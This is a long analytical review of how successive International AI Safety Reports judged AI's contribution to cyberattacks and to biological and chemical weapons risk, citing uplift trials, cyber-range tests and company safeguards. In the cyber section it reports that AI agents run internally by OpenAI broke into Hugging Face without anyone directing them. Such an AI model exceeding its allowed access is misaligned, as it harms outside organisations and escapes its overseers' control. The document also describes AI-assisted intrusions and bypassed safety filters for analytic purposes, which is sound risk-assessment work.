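Tests can establish what AI is able to do, but evidence of how attackers use it comes mainly from threat reports by AI and security companies. An AI company typically finds a suspicious account, reviews the user's requests, closes the account and publishes a description of the activity. This is direct evidence of use, but the company sees only activity on its own product. It can't see attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so the reports can't measure attackers' total use of AI.

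In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decision points. The remaining 10–20% may have included work the models could not have done. Even so, this went well beyond the translation and script-fixing that attackers used AI for a year earlier. Security researchers have also found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running and uses it to generate code that antivirus programs won't recognise, though the malware depends on an account that the service can suspend.

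The 2026 Report compared such accounts with trends in attacks. One source had found that ten major ransomware families stole 92.7% more data, and another that attempts to steal passwords and other credentials rose by 23%. The Report judged that AI's contribution to these increases was limited and probably secondary to other causes, but that some of the attackers would not have acted without AI. It expressed more confidence that AI had contributed to the growth of phishing, which it included only for comparison. Better detection could also make attacks appear more frequent. So the evidence that attackers have adopted AI is much stronger than the evidence that AI has increased the harm they do.

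The case for concern rests partly on official forecasts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient, a phrase it uses for a confidence of 95–100%. The agency can draw on intelligence that outside researchers do not see. But its high confidence applies to a modest claim, since even a small improvement in attackers' productivity would make it true. The forecast does not cover how much more damage attackers will do, and the agency also expects AI to offer opportunities for defenders.

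### Attackers or defenders

The assessment changed least on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In 2024 Bengio found no substantial evidence that it favoured attackers. He and his colleagues called the overall effect "unclear" in January 2025 and still described it as uncertain in 2026.

The main argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one serious flaw, whereas defenders have to find and fix all of them. Defenders are also slower to adopt new tools. A hospital with a small security budget and a mixture of old systems may not be able to afford AI-based protection. The operator of an electricity substation has to satisfy strict rules before changing anything, and there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. Criminals have none of these constraints, and they can download an open-weight model to avoid monitoring by its developer.

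Defenders also face a delay between finding a flaw and removing it. A patch works only once it is installed, and organisations often have to test it first to make sure it doesn't interrupt their work. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, many systems remained exposed for weeks although a patch was available. By October 2025, the time defenders had to respond after a flaw was disclosed had shrunk to days in some cases.

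Defenders also have advantages. An attack usually takes several steps, and defenders can notice it at any of them. They can also search their own source code before release and repair flaws that no attacker has seen. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite this way. AI might also rewrite old programs to make them safer, or check the design of computer chips. The cost can be low. In DARPA's final, the systems spent about $152 per task and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

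In the 2025 Report, Bengio argued that AI was likely to favour attackers only if it automated attack tasks but not the matching defences, or if attackers had access to the best systems and some defenders did not. The results of DARPA's contest bear on the first condition. Finding and fixing flaws both improved quickly, but fixing lagged behind. When Zhang and colleagues tested two general AI coding tools, experts found that 38–46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did or introduced a new flaw. The more accurate contest finalists still got 16–21% wrong. A faulty patch may leave a system open to attack while its owner thinks it is safe, and an attacker's exploit has to work only once.

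This does not show that attackers have the advantage. The contest rewarded inputs that crash a program, and an attacker must do much more than that to take control of a machine. DARPA also arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems for anyone to use free of charge, which helps the volunteers who maintain open-source software, although attackers can download the same systems. The practical difficulty for governments is that strict limits on cyber-related requests could stop defenders from using AI to look for flaws in their own systems.

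If AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers, the most dangerous time would be before defenders have used it to repair systems already in use. Bengio warned in 2025 of a transition period in which attackers with AI could search older code that nobody had examined with such tools. In a 2026 open letter with more than 100 signatories, technology leaders including OpenAI and Anthropic similarly warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Companies that sell AI security tools have a commercial interest in that message, but the argument does not depend on them.

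### Long attacks since February 2026

In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. This was a reasonable reading of evidence from before December 2025, but it was soon out of date.

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice. One range requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and became the first model to complete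 both of the institute's ranges.

In the simple calculation at the start of this section, a 30% chance of finishing 32 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance to about 98.4%. A small improvement at each step would therefore double the number of completed attacks, though ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. An attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. With a 60% chance on each independent attempt, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

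The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*, a summary on the developer site DEV, lists AISI's caveats about the first result. Researchers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the staff and make the next one harder. Progress has continued, however, and in early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page reported that OpenAI models had passed what it describes as the hardest UK cybersecurity test.

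*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal or government had directed the agents to do it, so this was not a case of malicious use. But it shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, which the range tests could not establish.

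These results mean that the 2026 judgement on long attacks no longer describes the best systems. The writers' other reservation, about AI's overall effect on the scale and severity of attacks, has held up better. Governments did become more alarmed. In June 2026 the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, called for urgent action because advanced AI was about to make offensive hacking much more powerful, according to Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that they expected AI to outpace current security practice within months. Like the British forecast, this warning concerned the future and did not measure damage already done.

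In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* (2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks describe an unusual number of serious flaws and incidents within a few weeks, which led some experts to call the month "Black October". They attribute this to AI both finding vulnerabilities and helping hackers exploit them. In such cases AI assists human attackers, as Bengio and colleagues had described in February, but the models are now much stronger.

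However, a newly found flaw may never lead to an attack, because defenders can repair it before anyone exploits it. A series of incidents also cannot show which of them would have happened without AI.

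## Biological weapons: from unclear assistance to precautionary safeguards

The cyber assessment changed partly because companies caught attackers using AI, but no edition of the report describes a biological attack in which AI played a part. The evidence on biological risk comes from exams for AI models and trials with volunteers. Between 2024 and 2026, models overtook most specialists in the exams, but there was still little evidence that a beginner could use the models' answers to make a weapon. The clearest change came in 2025, when three leading companies added protections to new models before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous.

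### How the wording changed

In May 2024 the Interim Report concluded that general-purpose AI for biological uses presented no "clear current threat", but that future threats were hard to rule out. It said AI might add to the danger by spreading knowledge and expertise, so that more people could attempt an attack, or by extending what skilled people can make. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped anyone obtain a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) better than the internet did. No study had tested whether it helped with hands-on laboratory work.

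By January 2025, evidence was growing that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. The newest models could write better technical plans than people with a relevant PhD. Bengio still called their practical value to novices uncertain, because someone with a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

The October 2025 update says that AI systems "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons. The summary at the start of the same chapter goes further, describing AI as already "uplifting" biological threats. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated.

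The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, said that AI matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It added that major developers had released some models with stronger safeguards after their tests could not rule out that these models could help novices make such weapons. The report still described the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed.

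### The early uplift studies

Two controlled studies from 2024 illustrate the state of the evidence when the Interim Report called it mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares their designs with those of later work. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In one study, a red-team exercise, fifteen teams played the attackers, using either a language model and the web or the web alone. The teams with AI did not do significantly better. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

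In the other study, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, giving some GPT-4 and web access and the rest only web access. GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. The "mixed" evidence therefore ranged from no effect to a slight one. An earlier classroom exercise had found that chatbots supplied relevant information, but it could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group.

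These results are weak evidence that the models of 2024 were harmless. With 15 teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it tested, which guards against false positives but makes a modest effect easier to miss. The Interim Report questioned in a footnote whether statistical significance is a good way to measure this kind of risk. Nobody had settled how much extra help would count as dangerous. Both studies dealt with information and planning, so they could not show what the participants would have been able to do in a laboratory.

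### OpenAI's tests of o1

The January 2025 assessment leaned heavily on a single model, OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. The main scores in the 2025 Report are these:

| Test | Earlier OpenAI model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions about releasing a biological weapon | 15% | 80% |
| Laboratory instructions preferred to those of a PhD holder | 55% | 80% |
| Accuracy in spotting errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% |
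| Threat plans rated better than those of experts with a PhD | Not given | 72% |

In the two comparisons with PhD holders, a score of 50% means the judges had no preference. GPT-4 was therefore about level with the experts at writing laboratory instructions, and o1 was clearly ahead. Expert judges also found details in o1's plans that they could not find online, which is closer to evidence of uplift than a high exam mark is. But o1 often left out crucial safety information, and a beginner who followed its instructions could have had a serious accident.

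The rise from 15% to 80% is the most striking result and among the hardest to interpret. It compares o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The 2025 Report's chart presents the scores as the percentage of questions each model got right, while the main text appears to describe the same 80% as success in a simulated delivery task, which sounds much closer to practice. Bengio noted that details of the tests were not available, so it was unclear how well the tests captured the practical difficulties.

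OpenAI raised o1's risk rating from "low" to "medium" because it concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It did not assess whether o1 was useful to novices, so the higher rating reflected only the risk from people with years of training. In 2025 the companies turned their attention to novices, who far outnumber experts.

### The virology test and the 94% figure

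The best-known result in the 2026 edition comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts who took it, who answered questions in their own specialities. The test requires knowledge that virologists consider rare.

According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. Guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. Experts averaged 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

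The 94% figure therefore ranks the model against experts who got most of the questions wrong, and a model could reach it while also getting many of them wrong. The experts were also barred from asking colleagues, which makes them look weaker than they would be at work. The result is still important because AI showed, at least on this test, a good deal of the practical knowledge that scientists gain through experience. Critics had often argued that it lacked this knowledge and could only repeat textbooks.

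A chart in the same edition shows the best models approaching or exceeding experts on a range of similar tests. All the chart's data come from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies know their models best and can test them without safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily check the results.

### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability and the protections for each level. All three companies invoked their policies for biological risks within a few months of each other.

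Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, which it had not used before. This level requires both stronger security against theft of the model and restrictions designed to limit its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for Level 3, but could not rule out that further testing would find it.

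Part of the reason was a controlled trial in which people worked on harmless stand-ins for steps towards obtaining a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* records an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This means people with Opus 4 did roughly two and a half times as well as those with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues call this substantial assistance, and it is their main reason for describing the uplift evidence as mixed rather than simply negative. However, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had samples of only 8 to 10 people, so a few unusually able participants could have changed the ratio considerably.

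Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" level of its framework. OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift", meaning help for people with little scientific training. It then treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High capability and activated the corresponding safeguards for the first time. OpenAI called this a precautionary approach because it lacked definitive evidence that the models could help a novice create a biological weapon.

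Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google DeepMind model to trigger an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk under the company's policy. Google DeepMind based its decision on a positive finding that the model had enough knowledge of the subject to warrant the alert, though it did not find that the model would help someone build a weapon. The 2026 Report's list of key developments obscures this positive finding by describing the year's decisions only as cases in which tests could not rule out a danger.

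The new safeguards are mostly filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. They have improved, but researchers have still found ways around them. They also do nothing about open-weight models, whose protections users can remove.

### "Could not rule out" and "found"

"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "found", and how much weaker depends on the trial. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs special safeguards if it at least doubles a novice's chance of completing some task. The developer runs a trial and calculates the range of effects compatible with the results.

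| Range compatible with the results | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.5 times the chance without AI | It has ruled out a doubling |
| 0.8 to 3 times | It could not rule out a doubling |
| 2.2 to 3 times | It has found at least a doubling |

The middle result is compatible with a large uplift or none, because a trial with very few participants gives a wide range whatever the model can do. Exams have a similar weakness. When a model could answer hardly any questions about biological weapons, its developer could be fairly confident that it was of little use to a novice. Once a model answers nearly all of them, the developer can no longer be confident of that, but the high score doesn't show that a novice could succeed either.

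In the middle case, a developer that waits for proof of danger would release the model as usual, while one that wants proof of safety would add protections. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies took the second approach in 2025. Their decisions are good evidence that the earlier reasons for reassurance no longer held, but give little indication of how much the models would help a real attacker.

### The argument over the remaining barriers

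The case for treating these decisions as grounds for greater concern starts from the argument, reported in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), that missing a real biological danger does vastly more harm than reacting to a false one. An unnecessary filter blocks some legitimate biologists, but the lack of a necessary one could contribute to an epidemic. On this view, waiting for conclusive studies also carries risks, which critics of precaution tend to leave out.

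The change in companies' risk assessments also supports concern. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" and o1 "medium", yet within a year it could no longer rule out the level above. Three competitors reached similar decisions within months, even though filters cost money and annoy customers. The companies' agreement isn't conclusive, because a company may also gain from a reputation for caution or from advertising a powerful model.

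Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than the companies did. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They want better benchmarks, built around the tasks an attacker would have to complete, and think wider measures may also be needed.

Bengio and colleagues cite experts who argue that, even with instructions from an AI system, a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The 2025 Report adds that even state weapons programmes with money and trained staff have failed at large-scale production and effective delivery.

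An invented example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose an untrained person has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. The chance of managing all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.25%. That is still very small because the other barriers remain, but it is two and a half times as high as before, so someone who stresses the barriers and someone who stresses the uplift could both be right.

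The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful. Perhaps only trained biologists could complete the laboratory work, and they could have written the plan without help. Better plans for everyone else would then add almost nothing to the risk. How much AI adds to the risk therefore depends largely on whether it helps novices with the most difficult stage, which is why the debate has focused on hands-on skill.

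Biologists call much of this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but that diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think that the simplest routes to harm require little of it, a claim that is hard to check in public.

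American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, a figure that has been cited as evidence that ordinary laboratory skills are common. But nearly all those graduates had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker may lack. Automation could also eventually reduce the need for such skills. The 2025 Report describes an automated laboratory that completed 20 rounds of design and testing in two months, compared with 6 to 12 months by hand. But such equipment is expensive and still breaks down, and nobody has systematically tested whether it can do the laboratory tasks that weapons work would require.

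### The laboratory trial of 2026

Two weeks after the 2026 Report came out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the funders. Bengio and colleagues had mentioned a Forum-funded study whose results were not yet available, and it was almost certainly this one.

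The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Everyone worked without instruction, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Such studies use harmless substitutes because laws and treaties restrict research on weapons. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

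Participants with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial came close to testing how much the models could help a novice if the companies had not added their 2025 protections.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the web (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference means little. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial found no uplift but could not rule out the doubling in the earlier example.

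Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended almost every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

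The effect was smaller than most people had expected. The trial's designers had assumed that 40% of the AI group and 19% of the web group would complete the central tasks. A separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. One of the trial's senior authors, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, said the result had surprised many experts (METR, 2026). The web group's result was also surprising, because it was lower than either forecast.

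Hong and colleagues suggest that exams overstate how much a model can help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the other group grew more certain that AI would have helped them.

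The trial was in some ways easier than what an attacker working alone would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to join into a complete project. But an attacker might be more motivated, spend longer on the work or be better at using AI. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

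Even a large effect in a laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

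### Bad advice or lack of skill

The low completion rates seemed to confirm that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) cast doubt on this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with choosing materials, which a person could do entirely on a computer.

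The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most failed at the laboratory work. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29).

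In many cases the models had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. Better advice might not have let the other participants succeed at the same rate, since those who made the right choice may also have been more careful at the bench. The sources also overlap, since SecureBio, the biosecurity group that carried out the reanalysis with the research institute RAND, published the argument by Jia and colleagues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier. Still, the finding weakens the most comforting reading of the trial, that hands-on skill is the main barrier. That barrier may last for years, whereas developers are constantly trying to correct wrong advice.

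A study of computer-based tasks points the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work, and compared those who could use AI with those who had only the web. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the experts' average of 22%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores.

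The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that participants did not always know when to trust them. The AI group's advantage over the web group disappeared on the one problem where the organisers provided the key scientific paper, with the AI group scoring 53% and the web group 58%. Much of the uplift on that kind of problem may come from finding the right source, though the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, a poor result for the safeguards as they stood in 2025.

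*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This supports the 2026 Report's description of the evidence as mixed, but weakens one of its stronger statements, that AI seemed able to give substantially more assistance than the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues had added that larger studies were needed to confirm this, and a larger trial later did not confirm it for novices in a laboratory. Their account of what companies could not rule out is unaffected, because the trial could not rule out a sizeable uplift either and used models that are now more than a year old.

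### Newer models and trained users

Models' exam scores have continued to rise. SecureBio reports that a model it tested in 2026, before release, outperformed every expert on the virology test. Comparing models with experts on this test can now reveal little further progress, and it was already a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory.

Few trials with people have been done on the newest models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese one. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is stronger than the design supports, because no group worked without AI. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models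 are at an early stage.

OpenAI's latest tests measure more than whether a model can help novices. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes descriptions of three tests from the document OpenAI published with its November 2026 models. One measures whether a model can predict the outcome of biology experiments, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model has to come up with new methods in computational biology, which are graded for accuracy and originality. In the third, the model runs as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. OpenAI explains that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The Interim Report would have placed these abilities under raising the ceiling, and they would be most useful to people who already know what to do with the results.

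The 2026 Report left open whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices. Experts are more likely than novices to use specialised tools that design proteins or predict the properties of viruses, although chatbots are making these tools easier to use. The report cites a study which found that 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to design a substantially altered virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria.

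The first public cases of concern also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research with worrying potential. Laboratory trials with novices provide little evidence about such users, who already have the skills and often the equipment. Anthropic blocked the activity under its own policy, and Gounder notes that no law required it to.

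## Chemical weapons: left out in 2024 and paired with biology since

Chemical weapons harm people with toxic substances, while biological weapons use living organisms, viruses or toxins (poisons that organisms make). No edition of the report has a separate section on chemical weapons, and where the report pairs them with biological weapons, most of the evidence is about the biological ones. The uplift trials in the previous section all involved biological tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether AI would help anyone make a chemical weapon.

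### How each edition handled chemistry

In May 2024 Bengio gave "insufficient scientific work" as the reason for not assessing chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, so the omission was not a finding that chemical risk was low. Two years earlier, researchers had shown that drug-design software could propose highly toxic molecules, and the Interim Report briefly mentions AI's design abilities in chemistry. But it cites no studies comparing what people could do in chemistry with and without AI, while it cites a few for biology.

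The 2025 Report added chemical attacks to a section heading, but its evidence on language models was still mostly about biology. The section's main chart shows the models' scores on six tasks, all about biological weapons. Bengio acknowledged that AI risk assessments often concentrated on catastrophes such as pandemics and overlooked the spread of chemical weapons and toxins.

The First Key Update has a section on "Biological risk" and mentions chemistry only when describing companies' safeguards. Given the update's rule for choosing topics, its writers had probably seen little new on chemical weapons.

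The 2026 Report restored the paired heading. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could provide detailed information relevant to both kinds of weapon, but that chemical risk evaluations had received less attention than biological ones. The rest of the section also gives more attention to biological weapons. The 2025 Report has a diagram of how chemical and biological products are developed, while the equivalent diagram in 2026 covers only biological weapons. Most of the protective measures in the 2026 section, such as screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks and developing antiviral drugs, would not help against a chemical attack.

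### Why chemical weapons are not grouped with nuclear ones

Developers' safety rules often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. This is convenient for a company that wants to forbid help with all four, but less useful for assessing risk, because readers can easily take evidence about one kind of weapon as evidence about the others. For example, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 cover all four kinds, but the trial that helped prompt them tested steps towards a biological weapon.

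The 2025 Report separates chemical and biological weapons from nuclear and radiological ones. Bengio wrote that the first two were of particular concern because the materials were relatively easy to obtain and information about them was widely available. He considered AI less likely to widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly because their materials, such as enriched uranium, are so hard to acquire.

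The argument about materials is sound as a comparison with nuclear weapons, but it does not mean that the materials for chemical weapons are easy to get. The same section describes restricted access to dangerous materials, and to some of their ingredients, as a key defence. It adds that skilled chemists can sometimes get around these controls and that AI can help identify alternatives.

The argument about information is weaker. If instructions are already widely available, more people might attempt an attack, but AI would help them less. Bengio applied both arguments to chemical and biological weapons, so neither explains why biology has received more attention. A more likely reason is that biological weapons could cause a pandemic.

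Treating nuclear and radiological weapons together also obscures that radiological weapons are easier to obtain. They spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry use such material. The 2025 Report raises a separate concern about nuclear weapons that does not depend on anyone gaining access to one. Governments might let AI systems decide whether to launch them, which some experts fear would make critical errors or a loss of control more likely.

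### Software that proposes toxic molecules

The fullest recent assessment of AI and chemical weapons is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published outside the series by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* presents the findings of a working group of 15 specialists who studied AI for the organisation during 2025. The group relied on published research and expert presentations, and did not run trials to measure how much AI helps people.

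The best-known example of AI's chemical weapons risk is a drug-design study that predates the Interim Report. Drug developers use software to propose new molecules and predict which would be safe and effective. The researchers altered a commercial model to look for toxic molecules, and it generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report cite research of this kind.

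The study showed that a tool built for medicine could easily be used to design toxic molecules. But the researchers did not make any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted. Such predictions can be accurate. The OPCW group cites a model with an average balanced accuracy of 87% across nine kinds of toxicity test, compared with 81% reproducibility for the animal tests themselves. Balanced accuracy averages the share of toxic chemicals that a model labels toxic and the share of harmless ones that it labels harmless.

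Even so, most of the molecules on a computer's list could be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 candidates are extremely toxic and the rest are harmless, and that a model classifies 87% of each group correctly. It would flag 87 of the toxic molecules and about 13,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged molecules would be extremely toxic. That proportion would be higher if more of the candidates were toxic, but someone would still have to make and test the flagged molecules to find out which predictions were right.

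A novice who wants to harm people also has little need for a new molecule, because toxic substances are already known. New designs would matter more to a government or skilled group that wanted a weapon that existing controls don't cover or detectors would miss. The drug-design study is therefore better evidence that AI might help experts make new weapons than that it would let more people make chemical weapons.

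It is also not direct evidence about chatbots, because the software was a specialised design tool. The 2026 Report notes, however, that developers are adding chat interfaces to chemical design software, which lets people without expertise operate it. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use and called the effect on overall risk unclear.

### Software that plans how to make them

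Chemists often plan a synthesis backwards, starting with the molecule they want and working out which simpler ingredients could produce it. AI tools can now learn the rules of reactions from large databases and suggest a series of steps. The OPCW group concluded that these tools could lower the technical barriers to planning and save time. Some suppliers of these tools do little or nothing to check who their users are.

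As in biology, an attacker needs more than a plan. The historical barriers the group lists include getting ingredients and equipment, gaining practical experience, and scaling up from a small experiment. AI may help with some troubleshooting, but in OpenAI's tests o1 left out safety details, including warnings that an experiment would produce an explosive substance along the way.

Automated laboratories could remove some of the practical work. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. A RAND study cited by the group identified 15 organisations that offer such services. Self-driving laboratories also use AI to choose the next experiment based on the results of the last. Someone could in principle design a molecule and have it made without handling any chemicals. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases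 of ingredients and equipment might then see only part of the activity. However, the cloud laboratory provider could check its customers and refuse orders.

The group's more worrying statements are about people with little training. It writes that AI and automation may "deskill" complex tasks and open them to more users. Chemistry may well follow the same pattern as biology, but even the specialist body for chemical weapons has to take some of its evidence from biology. One of its main sources on deskilling is a paper on AI and synthetic biology, and its proposal to test models for dangerous abilities before release comes from work on biological tools.

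Defenders could use the same software. Detectors usually identify a chemical by comparing its signal with a library of known ones, which fails when the substance is new. AI can predict the signals of chemicals that no laboratory has measured. There is also little public information about the substances in four entries that governments added to the treaty's Schedule 1 in 2020. AI could estimate their properties and so help inspectors choose protective equipment. The OPCW group recommends that the organisation use AI to look for gaps in existing controls before an attacker finds them.

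### AlphaFold 3 and the 90% figure

According to the 2025 Report, the ability of biological AI to predict how proteins interact with small molecules rose from 42% to 90% in 2024. This figure seems to be about chemistry, and Bengio notes that both medicines and chemical weapons contain small molecules. The result comes from AlphaFold 3, a model by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the 3D shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them.

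In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) ran the test on 428 known structures in which a small molecule is bound to a protein. For each, they aligned the predicted binding pocket with the real one and measured how far the small molecule's atoms were from their true positions. A prediction counted as correct if the typical error (the root-mean-square deviation) was below 2 ångströms, or 0.2 billionths of a metre, slightly longer than an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms.

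The test was a fair measure of this skill. The version of AlphaFold 3 used for it was trained without any of the 428 structures, and it beat older programs that were given information from the solved structures. But Abramson and colleagues also trained a version that received information about the binding pocket, which makes the task easier. Bengio did not specify which version scored 90%. If it was the version given pocket information, and the program that scored 42% had none, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

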